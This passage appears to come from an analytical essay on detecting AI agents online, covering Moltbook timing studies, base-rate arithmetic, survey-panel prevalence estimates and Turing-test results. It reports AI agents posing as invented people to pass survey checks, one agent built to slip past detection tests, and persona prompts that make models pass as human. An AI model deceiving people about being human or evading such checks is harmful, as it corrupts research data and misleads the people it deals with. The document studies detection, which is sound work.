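Suppose an account's posts are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 hours apart. The mean gap is 4 hours, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the gaps typically stray from the mean, is about 0.06 hours. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.02. A second account with gaps of 0.2, 9, 1, 0.5 and 9.3 hours has the same mean, but its standard deviation is about 4.2 hours, so its coefficient is about 1.05. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and would class these two accounts differently even though they post equally often.

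The data covered 55,932 accounts over two weeks. Only 9,838 of them, or 17.6 per cent, had the five posts that Li required to classify an account. Of these, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent human-influenced, and 29.9 per cent fell in between.

Shambaugh summarised this study as estimating that 54 per cent of Moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots. Li's figure is narrower, because it counts accounts rather than activity and leaves out the large majority of accounts, which posted fewer than five times. Also, an owner who occasionally tells a real agent to post is not masquerading as a bot.

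### Why irregular timing is weak evidence of a person

Li acknowledges having no accounts known to be autonomous or human-directed on which to check the method. Its hit rate and false positive rate are therefore unknown, so 15.3 per cent is not an estimate of how many agents were autonomous. If the method catches 90 per cent of autonomous accounts and wrongly includes 10 per cent of the rest, about 7 per cent of the accounts were autonomous. If it catches 30 per cent and wrongly includes 5 per cent, about 41 per cent were.

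The test probably misses many autonomous agents. One reason is that an agent can wake without posting. If it wakes exactly every four hours and posts on a random fraction *p* of its visits, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half its visits scores about 0.71, in Li's ambiguous range. To score below 0.5, it must post on more than three-quarters of its visits, even if no person intervenes.

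An agent that reacts to others will look even less regular. If it posts whenever an event occurs, and those events arrive at random but at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts equals their mean. Its coefficient of variation is then 1, which is Li's threshold for human influence. If the events come in bursts, as human activity tends to, the coefficient will be higher.

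Li reduced this problem by leaving comments out of the calculation, but a new post can also be a response to something. Shambaugh met the same difficulty when he plotted MJ Rathbun's activity by time of day. Much of that activity was in response to other people, so he concluded that the plot reflected the habits of users in the United States more than the agent's. One agent in the study by Lai and colleagues said it posted "not on a schedule". If that is accurate, Li's test could easily misclassify it as a human-directed account.

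The test can also wrongly class accounts as autonomous. Accounts that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that visits every four hours makes only six visits a day. Some may have visited more often, since Zenity Labs reports a 30-minute cycle for Moltbook agents. Others may have been simple scripts, which post regularly because they make no choices. Li points out that an operator can also schedule instructions at regular intervals. Some accounts will also look regular by chance. Among accounts with only five posts, made at random times, between 13 and 20 per cent would score below 0.5, depending on which of the two usual formulas for the standard deviation one applies.

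### The shutdown as a check

Li had no labelled cases and relied mainly on evidence from an unplanned outage. A security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, and the site cancelled every agent's login credentials before it reopened on 3 February. Owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand, so Li expected agents with closely involved owners to return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall.

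The shutdown itself makes accounts look irregular. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight, apart from one 44-hour break, would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.02, and Li would class it as human-influenced. (The start and end times in Li's methods section are 68 hours apart, not 44, which would raise the coefficient to about 1.56.) Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but does not mention removing the one caused by the shutdown. If that gap stayed in the data, every account that posted both before and after the shutdown had a long gap, while accounts that left earlier or joined later did not. The early returners could then have looked irregular simply because they had returned.

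Li is also inconsistent about which agents came back first. He suggests that the share of regular accounts rose to 47.9 per cent after the restart because scheduled agents resumed before human operators re-engaged, but elsewhere treats the early return of human-influenced agents as confirmation of the method. If either order would have supported the method, the shutdown is a weak test of it. An owner who reconnects an agent quickly is also paying attention to it, but may still let it write every post.

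The results also changed considerably between versions of the paper. In the 7 February version, Li classed 26.5 per cent of accounts as autonomous and 36.8 per cent as human-influenced. Five days later the figures were 15.3 and 54.8 per cent, after Li extended the period, excluded comments and raised the minimum from three posts to five. The shutdown check's comparison figure of 36.9 per cent appears in both versions, so it seems to belong to the older classification. In the earlier version, irregular accounts were also more likely to have owners with no followers and to post promotional material, which supported the method. In the later version, neither the owners' profiles nor the content was significantly associated with timing.

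These problems weaken Li's best-known conclusion, that no viral phenomenon on Moltbook began with a clearly autonomous account. Li traced six phenomena to the first account that mentioned each. Only four of those accounts had posted enough to classify, and three were irregular and one mixed. But only 15.3 per cent of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous, so four accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. Li also found that anti-human posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of all posts after the restart, which is equally consistent with the posts having depended on people and with a fashion having passed.

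### What timing can establish

Timing is much better evidence of automation than of autonomy. Li found four accounts that posted 131,399 comments, about a third of all comments in the first part of the study. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Such short gaps are hard to explain unless the same software, or at least the same operator, controlled the accounts.

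Lewis used even shorter gaps between comments to choose agents for close reading. One account, Dominus, posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. No one can type that fast, so the timing rules out a person composing the comments live. Lewis argues that it rules out human puppeteering, but a person could have produced the same gap by telling the agent what to say or by using a script to post prepared text.

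### Whether the problem is tractable

Li presented the timing test as an answer to the Network Contagion Research Institute, a group that studies how harmful content spreads online. The institute had examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days and judged that attributing posts to humans or AI was "fundamentally ambiguous". Li replied that the problem is "not inherently intractable" and needs better tools.

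Later studies have mostly avoided the question. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) collected two months of Moltbook data on 175,036 agents but could not determine whether a given agent was autonomous, human-directed or human-operated, because the site does not verify this. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or roughly once every three and a half minutes. It treats the site's posting volumes as a sign of substantial automation, but does not check that all the accounts were non-human.

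Lai and colleagues, who had the most data and also spoke to owners, note that Moltbook does not record whether an owner drafted or edited a post. *When Agents Talk* reports that people bypassed the site's agent verification to run spam campaigns. That makes it hard to accept the claim in the dataset *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) that Moltbook is "populated exclusively by autonomous AI agents".

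The institute's judgement still holds for an outsider who has only the public posts. Li is right that this need not be permanent, because the missing information exists in the messages between operators and their agents. Those messages were also missing in the MJ Rathbun case. Researchers could create labelled cases by running their own agents, as in Maverick, and sending instructions to some of them at recorded times while leaving the others alone. They could then measure how often timing correctly shows whether a person was directing an agent.

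Even a good result might not apply to agents outside Moltbook. Li's method depends on the agent posting on a schedule. An agent that answers its owner's email acts mostly when other people write to it, so its timing would be weak evidence of whether the owner had told it what to say.

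## Finding a few agents among millions

If agents are rare enough, a test that separates them from people well can still be wrong about nearly every account it flags. On a hypothetical platform with 10 million accounts, the kind of agents the observer is looking for run 1,000 and people run the rest. Nobody knows the true proportion on any large platform, so one in 10,000 is only an illustration.

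### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose the platform applies a test with a 99 per cent hit rate and a 1 per cent false positive rate to every account. The test flags 990 of the 1,000 agents. It also flags 1 per cent of the people, which is 99,990 accounts. Just under 1 per cent of the 100,980 flagged accounts are agents.

The platform needs a lower false positive rate. A higher hit rate would hardly help, since catching every agent would add only ten correct flags. For nine flags in ten to be right, the test can wrongly flag only about 110 of the 9,999,000 people alongside the 990 agents it catches. That is roughly 1 person in 90,000, a rate some 900 times lower than 1 per cent.

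The same arithmetic affects how to interpret a detection tool's precision, the share of its flags that are right. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, has a check for participants who use AI to write their answers. Gordon (2026) reported in *Authenticity checks* that it had a precision of 98.7 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.6 per cent. On the imagined platform, that false positive rate would produce about 60,000 wrong flags, so the check's precision would be at most 1.6 per cent even if it caught every agent.

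Prolific also advertises that when its newer check flags bots or AI agents, "it's correct 100% of the time based on our testing". In the test Gordon describes, half the respondents were agents. Precision measured on such a mixture does not apply to a population where agents are rare.

### How much evidence one account needs

The requirement is easier to use when restated as the evidence needed to flag a single account. Before the observer has any evidence, the odds that the account belongs to one of the agents are 1 to 9,999. For nine flags in ten to be right, the odds after the evidence must be 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be 9 × 9,999, or about 90,000.

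Hardly any single piece of evidence is that strong, but an observer with linked interactions can multiply their likelihood ratios. Adding the natural logarithms of the ratios is equivalent and simpler. The natural logarithm of 90,000 is 11.4, so the observer needs evidence whose logarithms add up to 11.4.

An interaction that adds 0.1 is only about 10 per cent more probable from an agent than from a human, too slight a difference for a reader to notice. But about 114 linked interactions are enough if they add 0.1 each on average. A flag from the 99 per cent test is stronger evidence and adds 4.6, so flags from two such tests leave roughly even odds, and flags from three are more than enough.

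A platform may well have 114 interactions from one account, but someone who has received one email has only one. If that email adds 0.1 nats of evidence, the odds that its sender is an agent rise from 1:9,999 to about 1:9,050. An agent that contacts each person once, or that chooses its interactions, may never give any single observer enough evidence to identify it.

The addition is correct only if each interaction gives the observer new information. A person might draft every reply in another program and paste it in. If pasting is more common among agents, each reply counts slightly against this person, and after a few hundred replies the total may pass 11.4. But the observer has learned only that this person pastes, and has counted that fact hundreds of times. Collecting more replies makes the mistake worse. To avoid it, the observer would have to compare agents with people who have the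 same habit, which requires knowing how common the habit is.

### When to stop collecting

An observer adding up evidence also has to decide when to stop. The standard rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald (1945) set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The observer keeps a running total for each account, starting at zero, and adds the logarithm of each interaction's likelihood ratio. Agent-like behaviour raises the total and human-like behaviour lowers it. The observer flags the account if the total reaches an upper limit, clears it if the total falls to a lower limit, and otherwise waits for another interaction.

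The limits depend on the errors that the observer will accept:

upper limit = ln[(1 − miss rate) ÷ false positive rate]

lower limit = ln[miss rate ÷ (1 − false positive rate)]

The miss rate is the share of agents that the test wrongly clears. With a miss rate of 1 per cent and a false positive rate of about 1 in 90,000, the upper limit is 11.4, as before, and the lower limit is −4.6. The lower limit is much closer to zero because the odds already favour a human.

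This greatly reduces the number of interactions needed. Suppose the contributions follow a bell curve that averages 0.1 for agents and −0.1 for humans. The test then needs an average of about 112 interactions to decide about an agent and about 46 to decide about a person. A test that used the same number of interactions for every account would need about 216 to match those error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

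Their proof assumes that the observer knows exactly how probable each observation is from an agent and from a human. No platform knows this for agents in general, because different models and instructions produce different behaviour. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) presents a method that does not need these probabilities. It uses an existing AI-text detector to score each new text and a text from a collection of human writing. Starting with one unit of imaginary money, it bets that the two scores will differ. If the source writes like the people in the collection, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching 200 units is at most 1 in 200. A language model's scores differ consistently from the human ones, so the winnings grow until they reach the 200-unit limit.

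Chen and Wang tried this on 500 news articles about the 2024 Olympics and on fake versions written by three Google models. When the variation in scores was known in advance, the best detectors identified a language model after about 100 texts on average. When the method had to estimate that variation from the first few texts, it typically needed about 300. Both figures are of the same order as the 114 in the example, but the numbers may be quite different for short messages from current agents, because the test used full news articles from models that are now old.

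The strictest false positive rate in those experiments was 1 in 200, which would still allow about 50,000 wrong flags on the imagined platform. The method can use a stricter limit, and the number of texts it needs should grow fairly slowly as the limit tightens, but the experiments do not test it anywhere near 1 in 90,000.

Chen and Wang also warn against flagging a source as soon as any one of its texts looks AI-generated. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts, and the errors are independent, a person who has written 114 posts has a 68 per cent chance of being flagged at least once, and that chance approaches 100 per cent as the number of posts grows.

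### Why a validation study can't certify the error rate

A platform would want to measure a false positive rate of 1 in 90,000 before relying on it. It could do this by running the test on people it knows are human and counting the errors, though a test that makes no errors on a small group may still make many on a large one.

If a test's false positive rate is *p*, the chance that it flags none of *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A study that finds no false positives among *n* people can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a drug trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no side effects does not show that a treatment never causes them.

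To show that the rate is below 1 in 90,000, the platform would need to test about 270,000 people without an error. With one error, it would need about 430,000. It might use records from before language-model agents existed, which would cover many people without anyone having to meet them. But those records include scripted bots, and people's habits and devices have changed since.

Prolific's validation study was much smaller. Its newer check, which looks for signs of an automated environment, flagged all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and none of the 124 that humans had. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its false positive rate at 3/124, or 2.4 per cent. On the imagined platform, that rate would produce 240,000 wrong flags, more than twice as many as the test at the start. The true rate may be far lower, but a sample of 124 people is too small to show that.

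The choice of participants also matters. Gordon writes that Prolific selected humans with high approval ratings to be confident that they were genuine. This was sensible, but it excluded newer and less reliable participants, whom a detector may be more likely to mistake for agents. The 125 agent surveys came from only five agents, which each completed the survey 25 times, and repeated runs of one agent give little information about others. If the five are treated as a random sample of all types of agent, a detector that caught all five could still miss up to 45 per cent of types.

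### Counting agents without identifying them

A test that is too inaccurate to accuse anyone may still help to estimate how many agents there are. The flag rate, meaning the share of all accounts that the test flags, is a mixture of correct and wrong flags:

flag rate = hit rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

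prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (hit rate − false positive rate)

On the imagined platform, the detector flags 1.0098 per cent of accounts. Subtracting the 1 per cent false positive rate leaves 0.0098 per cent, and dividing by 0.98 gives 0.01 per cent, or 1,000 accounts. This total is correct even though 99 per cent of the flags are wrong.

The estimate is correct only because the example supplies the exact false positive rate. When agents are this rare, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in that rate makes the estimate useless. If the observer believed the rate was 0.9 per cent, the formula would give about 11,200 agents, and at 1.1 per cent it would give a negative number.

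Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with rare diseases. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 per cent, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so it is consistent with zero. Most of the uncertainty comes from the test's validation, which included only 32 people without HIV.

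A test with no recorded false positives can leave just as much doubt. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) discusses a Spanish survey of some 61,000 people in which about 5 per cent tested positive for Covid-19 antibodies. The test had produced no false positives in validation, but the validation sample was small enough that the true false-positive rate could have been as high as 3.5 per cent. With the reported hit rate of 82.1 per cent, the formula puts prevalence at 6.1 per cent if the false-positive rate was zero and 1.9 per cent if it was 3.5 per cent. Surveying another million people would not have narrowed that range, because it came from uncertainty about the test's false-positive rate.

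When prevalence is low enough, the estimated range can include zero. In a Covid-19 study in Santa Clara County, California, 50 people tested positive on a test with a measured false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that the data were statistically compatible with nobody there having had the disease, but rejected that possibility on grounds of common sense.

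### Agents in online survey panels

Researchers have made counts of this kind on survey panels, the pools of people whom companies pay to answer questionnaires. They were responding largely to a concern raised in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025). Westwood built an AI agent that took surveys while posing as an invented person. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless respondents and simple bots. Westwood concluded that researchers could no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response". But the experiment tested what an agent could do, not how many agents were taking surveys, and Westwood wrote that "we lack a precise metric of the scope of the problem".

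Gordon led a study that tried to supply one using Prolific's check. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* describes 5,200 respondents recruited in 13 batches from ten platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the check flagged around 16 per cent of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, and fewer than 1 per cent of the roughly 4,800 from elsewhere. The study's abstract gives a range of 11 to 16 per cent for MTurk and 1 per cent or less for every other platform.

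If the check's hit rate is 100 per cent and its false positive rate is zero, as in the validation study, the formula leaves the estimated prevalence on MTurk at 16 per cent. If the false positive rate is 2.4 per cent, the highest rate consistent with that study, the estimate falls to about 14 per cent. False positives at that rate can't explain the MTurk result, but they could account for every flag on the other platforms. The low flag rates on those platforms suggest that the check rarely flags humans, since a false positive rate of 2.4 per cent would have produced more flags. But they can't show whether a few agents were present or none.

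The check may also have caught few AI agents. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI chatbots that the researchers ran through the survey did better than humans on nearly every measure and far better than the flagged respondents. Gordon thinks most of the flags came from scripted bots of a kind that has existed for decades. If so, 16 per cent is an estimate of automation on MTurk, and the share of AI agents was much lower.

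Prolific paid for the study, built the check and sells access to one of the panels that did well. Two of the authors work for the company and a third used to advise it. Retraction Watch reports that Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate, citing Prolific's financial stake, and objected that nobody could verify the results because the company had not given outside researchers access to the check. The funding alone does not make the figures wrong, and the other authors said Prolific had not paid them. The lack of access is a more serious problem, because each platform's estimate depends on error rates that only Prolific can measure.

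Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published an independent count in October 2026, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that many agents but few people failed, and treated anyone who failed at least one as a possible AI. This rule flagged 2.4 per cent of the people and every commercial agent working from simple instructions. They then surveyed between 76 and 205 respondents on each of seven panels. The third column below applies the correction formula to their results, with a hit rate of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of 2.4 per cent.

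| Panel | Failed at least one of five tests | Estimate after correction | Failed the typing test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 8.6% | 5.4% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% | 39.5% | 37.0% |

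Zhang and colleagues agree with the Prolific study about the best and worst panels. They found that MTurk is far worse than the rest and that Prolific's flag rate is statistically indistinguishable from that of people tested in person. They also found considerably more suspicious responses on several of the panels in between than Gordon's figure of 1 per cent or less would suggest. The two studies used different tests, and the panels may have changed between them, so the difference doesn't show that either result is wrong.

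The corrected estimates in the table are probably too high for one reason. People who take a survey at home can look up answers or paste in text, either of which can make them fail, while people beside a research assistant have little chance to do so. The false positive rate on the panels may therefore be above 2.4 per cent. If it were 6 per cent, the estimate for Prolific would fall to zero, while MTurk's would still be about 37 per cent.

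The estimates could also be too low, because the tests missed some agents. They caught only two-thirds of the runs in which a person helped ChatGPT's Atlas browser agent through the survey, though Zhang and colleagues suspect that a flaw in the survey's design lowered that figure. In a contest they held, outside experts built agents to complete the survey undetected. The tests caught all six agents whose builders knew nothing about the tests, but never caught another whose builder had full knowledge of them and could practise against them. That agent cost $6.23 per survey, for which a participant earned $1, and took nearly three times as long as a person. Zhang and colleagues reasonably infer that nobody would use it to make money from surveys, but this does not rule out its use by someone willing to pay to change a poll's result.

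Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that much of this debate conflates people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that hold a panel account and take surveys on their own. An agent of the last kind has to build a credible history while the panel company compares its behaviour across many surveys. Gordon is a co-author, and Rothschild has advised Prolific. The distinction is still useful, because a panel company with such histories can combine evidence that a researcher running one survey never sees.

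The best evidence for combining signals from an account's activity concerns people who get help from a chatbot. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) did not use detectors, but matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to the workers' 712,930 submissions. About 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but only 1 per cent of submissions involved it, and 5 per cent of the workers produced 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining signals from each worker's submissions across studies. That would work well for the heaviest users, but there would be hardly any signals to combine for a worker who has used ChatGPT once in a thousand submissions.

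### Harmful agents among harmless ones

So far, every user of the imagined platform except the 1,000 agents has been a person. This is no longer realistic, because millions of people have set up delegated agents. Suppose the owners of 1 million accounts have handed them to agents that answer email and book travel, and the platform is looking for 1,000 agents that defraud people.

The original test detects AI agents of any kind, so it now flags 990 harmful agents, 990,000 harmless ones and about 90,000 people. The share of flags that are harmful agents drops from 1 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, and will keep dropping as more people adopt agents.

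Even a perfect test for AI would not solve this. It would clear all the people but leave 1,001,000 agents, about one in 1,000 of them harmful. The test would supply a likelihood ratio of about 10, which is 2.3 of the 11.4 natural-log units of evidence the platform needs. The other 9.1 must come from evidence that separates harmful agents from harmless ones.

Signs of automation can't do much to distinguish a fraudster's agent from a bookkeeper's. Both may run on the same model and in the same software, so they can share the same prose, timing and browser. The platform has to examine what the account does, such as whether it asks strangers for money. Human fraudsters do the same things, so it might be better to look for fraud first and then check whether an AI was involved.

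Which agents are harmless also depends on the observer. A bookkeeper may accept an answer from a client's agent, but a pollster who wants the client's own opinion would not. The essay *Who Answered This Survey?* argues that people delegating their opinions this way is a bigger long-term problem for surveys than outright fraud. Even a panel that verified every member's identity could receive answers that no member had thought about.

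### What false accusations cost

If the platform suspended every account that the original test flagged, 99,990 people would lose their accounts. If they all appealed and each appeal took ten minutes to review, correcting the errors from one round of testing would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers who found an agent in only one case in a hundred might also stop looking carefully and clear some agents by mistake.

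Bot tests wrongly flag some kinds of people more often than others. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the survey researcher Leib Litman describes investigating suspected bots on survey platforms and finding that many were people in other countries who spoke little English and took surveys for money. Some were breaking the rules by taking surveys meant for residents of another country, and a researcher may be right to exclude them. But calling them bots is still an error, and an honest participant with weak English could look much the same.

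Some tests wrongly flag many humans. Prolific's trial included visual illusions meant to confuse AI systems. No agent passed all of them, but they also flagged nearly a third of the humans, whom Prolific had chosen for their good records. Zhang and colleagues discarded several tests because more than 16 per cent of the people they tested in person failed them. Without the in-person group for comparison, a researcher could have mistaken each failure for an AI.

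Many accusations rest on weaker evidence than a formal test. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers online. Of the 44 who reported having received AI-generated answers, 64 per cent cited an AI-like writing style and 43 per cent cited text that was too fluent or generic, while only 11 per cent had used an automated detector. Nobody has measured how often these researchers' impressions are wrong. Raw behavioural signals can also mislead. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 per cent of participants in a pilot study tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. That is suspicious, but some people copy a question to translate it or draft their answers elsewhere, so the figure is not a count of AI users.

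Survey workers accused of using AI can lose their pay, but mistakes on Prolific currently mostly favour the worker. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6 per cent of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7 per cent of the others. Where the instructions clearly prohibited AI, researchers approved all 60 of the assisted submissions that had a payment decision. Stricter enforcement would change this. Prolific now offers researchers twice their money back for participants flagged by its check, so researchers have no financial reason to dispute a wrong flag.

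Missing an agent can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. Those who had failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who had passed gave 1.04. Removing those who failed brought MTurk's average close to that of the people tested in person. The researchers take this as a sign that AI responses can distort a survey. However, people who use AI to answer surveys probably find it more acceptable, so removing them would bias the result in the other direction.

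The number of errors an observer should accept therefore depends on what happens to a flagged account. With the original test, 101 flags are wrong for every one that is right, so acting on all of them makes sense only if leaving an agent alone is at least 101 times as harmful as acting against a person. That could be true if the action is a short extra check at sign-in, but it is very unlikely if the action is closing the account.

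## How well people and models recognise an AI in conversation

Someone who hears from a stranger online often has only the conversation to judge by. How well people and models can recognise an AI from conversation alone depends on what the judge knows and controls.

### Judges who know it is a test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a modern version of Turing's game. In each round, an interrogator exchanged typed messages on a split screen with two "witnesses", one human and one AI. Both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which one was human. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers, who each played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. A typical game lasted about four minutes and eight messages.

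Jones and Bergen told all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them the rules of the game and some recent news. They also gave some models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak imitation. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI as the human.

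| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73 per cent of games, so they were right in only 27 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

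When interrogators choose between one human and one AI, their accuracy directly estimates AUC, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. AUC is the chance that the test scores a random agent as more agent-like than a random human, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The interrogators' AUC against GPT-4.5 with the persona was about 0.27. Reversing all their verdicts would have made them right about 73 per cent of the time, which means that they perceived a difference between the witnesses but misread it.

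Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators can only compare a witness with their own idea of how humans and AIs behave, and a model can match their idea of a human better than a real person does. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

The persona made a large difference. Without it, interrogators correctly chose the human over GPT-4.5 in 64 per cent of games. No condition in the study quite matches a delegated agent answering a bookkeeper, because even the models without a persona were instructed to seem human. An agent writing in its usual style might be easier to recognise than the better performers in the table, if the bookkeeper were looking for one.

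Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a second study in which all games lasted 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The 205 interrogators and witnesses, all from Prolific, exchanged a median of 22 messages per conversation. Interrogators did no better than guessing, choosing GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games and LLaMa 3.1 in 56 per cent, both with the persona. Among Prolific workers, the figure for LLaMa had been 65 per cent in the five-minute games, so the extra time may have helped a little, though a drop of that size could be chance.

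Familiarity with AI didn't help either. Neither people's knowledge of language models nor how often they used chatbots consistently predicted their accuracy.

### Whether a shared language and culture help

The undergraduates were more accurate than the Prolific workers against every AI in the table. Jones and Bergen think this may be because the students shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about local lunch spots or the latest slang. If so, judges from a small language community might be even more accurate.

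Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this in Finland. They expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail, because models train on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Each of 36 judges questioned another participant and the model, and saw the two answers side by side. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

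At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were too unsure to count. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the model passed. With so few judges, however, the result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35 to 67 per cent among those who decided. It is good evidence that the judges could not detect the model reliably, but they may still have done modestly better than chance.

The judges' local knowledge of the language misled them. Sixteen judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human across 23 verdicts on individual answers, of which two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. The model had been instructed to use everyday expressions, and in most of these cases the answer that sounded colloquial was the model's. In earlier games of this kind, where people posed as members of a group they did not belong to, language had been the most reliable giveaway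 because human impostors, unlike language models, struggle to pick up local speech.

The Finnish test also gives some evidence about how much the persona results depend on a skilled human prompt-writer. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and used the prompt it suggested instead of writing a persona themselves, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. That instruction may have helped, but the newer model still seems to have needed little human advice on how to seem human.

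### Judges who only read the transcript

Many people who come across an agent online only read what it has written to somebody else, so they can't choose the questions. In 2024 Rathi, Taylor and colleagues gave transcripts of Turing tests to people (a "displaced" test) and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (an "inverted" test). The human and AI judges were both less accurate than the people who had asked the questions, and both did worse than chance overall.

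Newer models are better than older ones at recognising an AI from a transcript. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested various models on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, asking which of the two witnesses was human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 76 per cent and the much older GPT-3.5 only 40 per cent. GPTZero, a commercial detector, reached 89 per cent. The comparison figure for humans, 55 per cent, seems to be the accuracy of the original interrogators in the same games, so it does not show how well people do when they only read the transcripts.

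The persona misled the language models almost as badly as it did people. Opus 4.6 was right 96 per cent of the time when the AI witness had no persona, and 59 per cent when the witness had one. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 93 to 58 per cent, and the human interrogators' fell from 69 to 40 per cent.

GPTZero did about equally well with and without the persona. Hager and colleagues attribute this to its method, which measures how predictable each word would be to a language model. A persona that changes the style of a message may leave that pattern largely intact. The same method fails on ELIZA, which is not a language model. GPTZero was right about it only 59 per cent of the time, whereas Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right every time.

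These results probably overstate how well the same tools would do on ordinary conversations. The interrogators were trying to expose an AI, so their questions may have drawn out more evidence than normal conversation does. The best AI judges were also released after the models they judged, and may have been trained on those models' writing.

A further difference is that the judges always had two transcripts to compare and knew that exactly one witness was an AI. When Hager and colleagues had GPTZero classify witnesses one at a time, its accuracy dropped from 89 to 77 per cent. If its errors were evenly divided between humans and AIs, a flag from it would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, which is useful evidence but far below the 90,000 that an observer needs when one account in 10,000 is an agent.

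The requirement to choose may also explain why another result looks so much worse. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reported that seven chatbots trying to tell humans from AIs identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. This doesn't establish that the chatbots noticed no difference, because a judge that is free to call everyone human will miss nearly every AI if it is reluctant to label anyone an AI. Three correct identifications could even be good evidence that the chatbots noticed a difference if they almost never mistook a human for an AI, so the count means little without their false positive rate.

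### People who have not been warned

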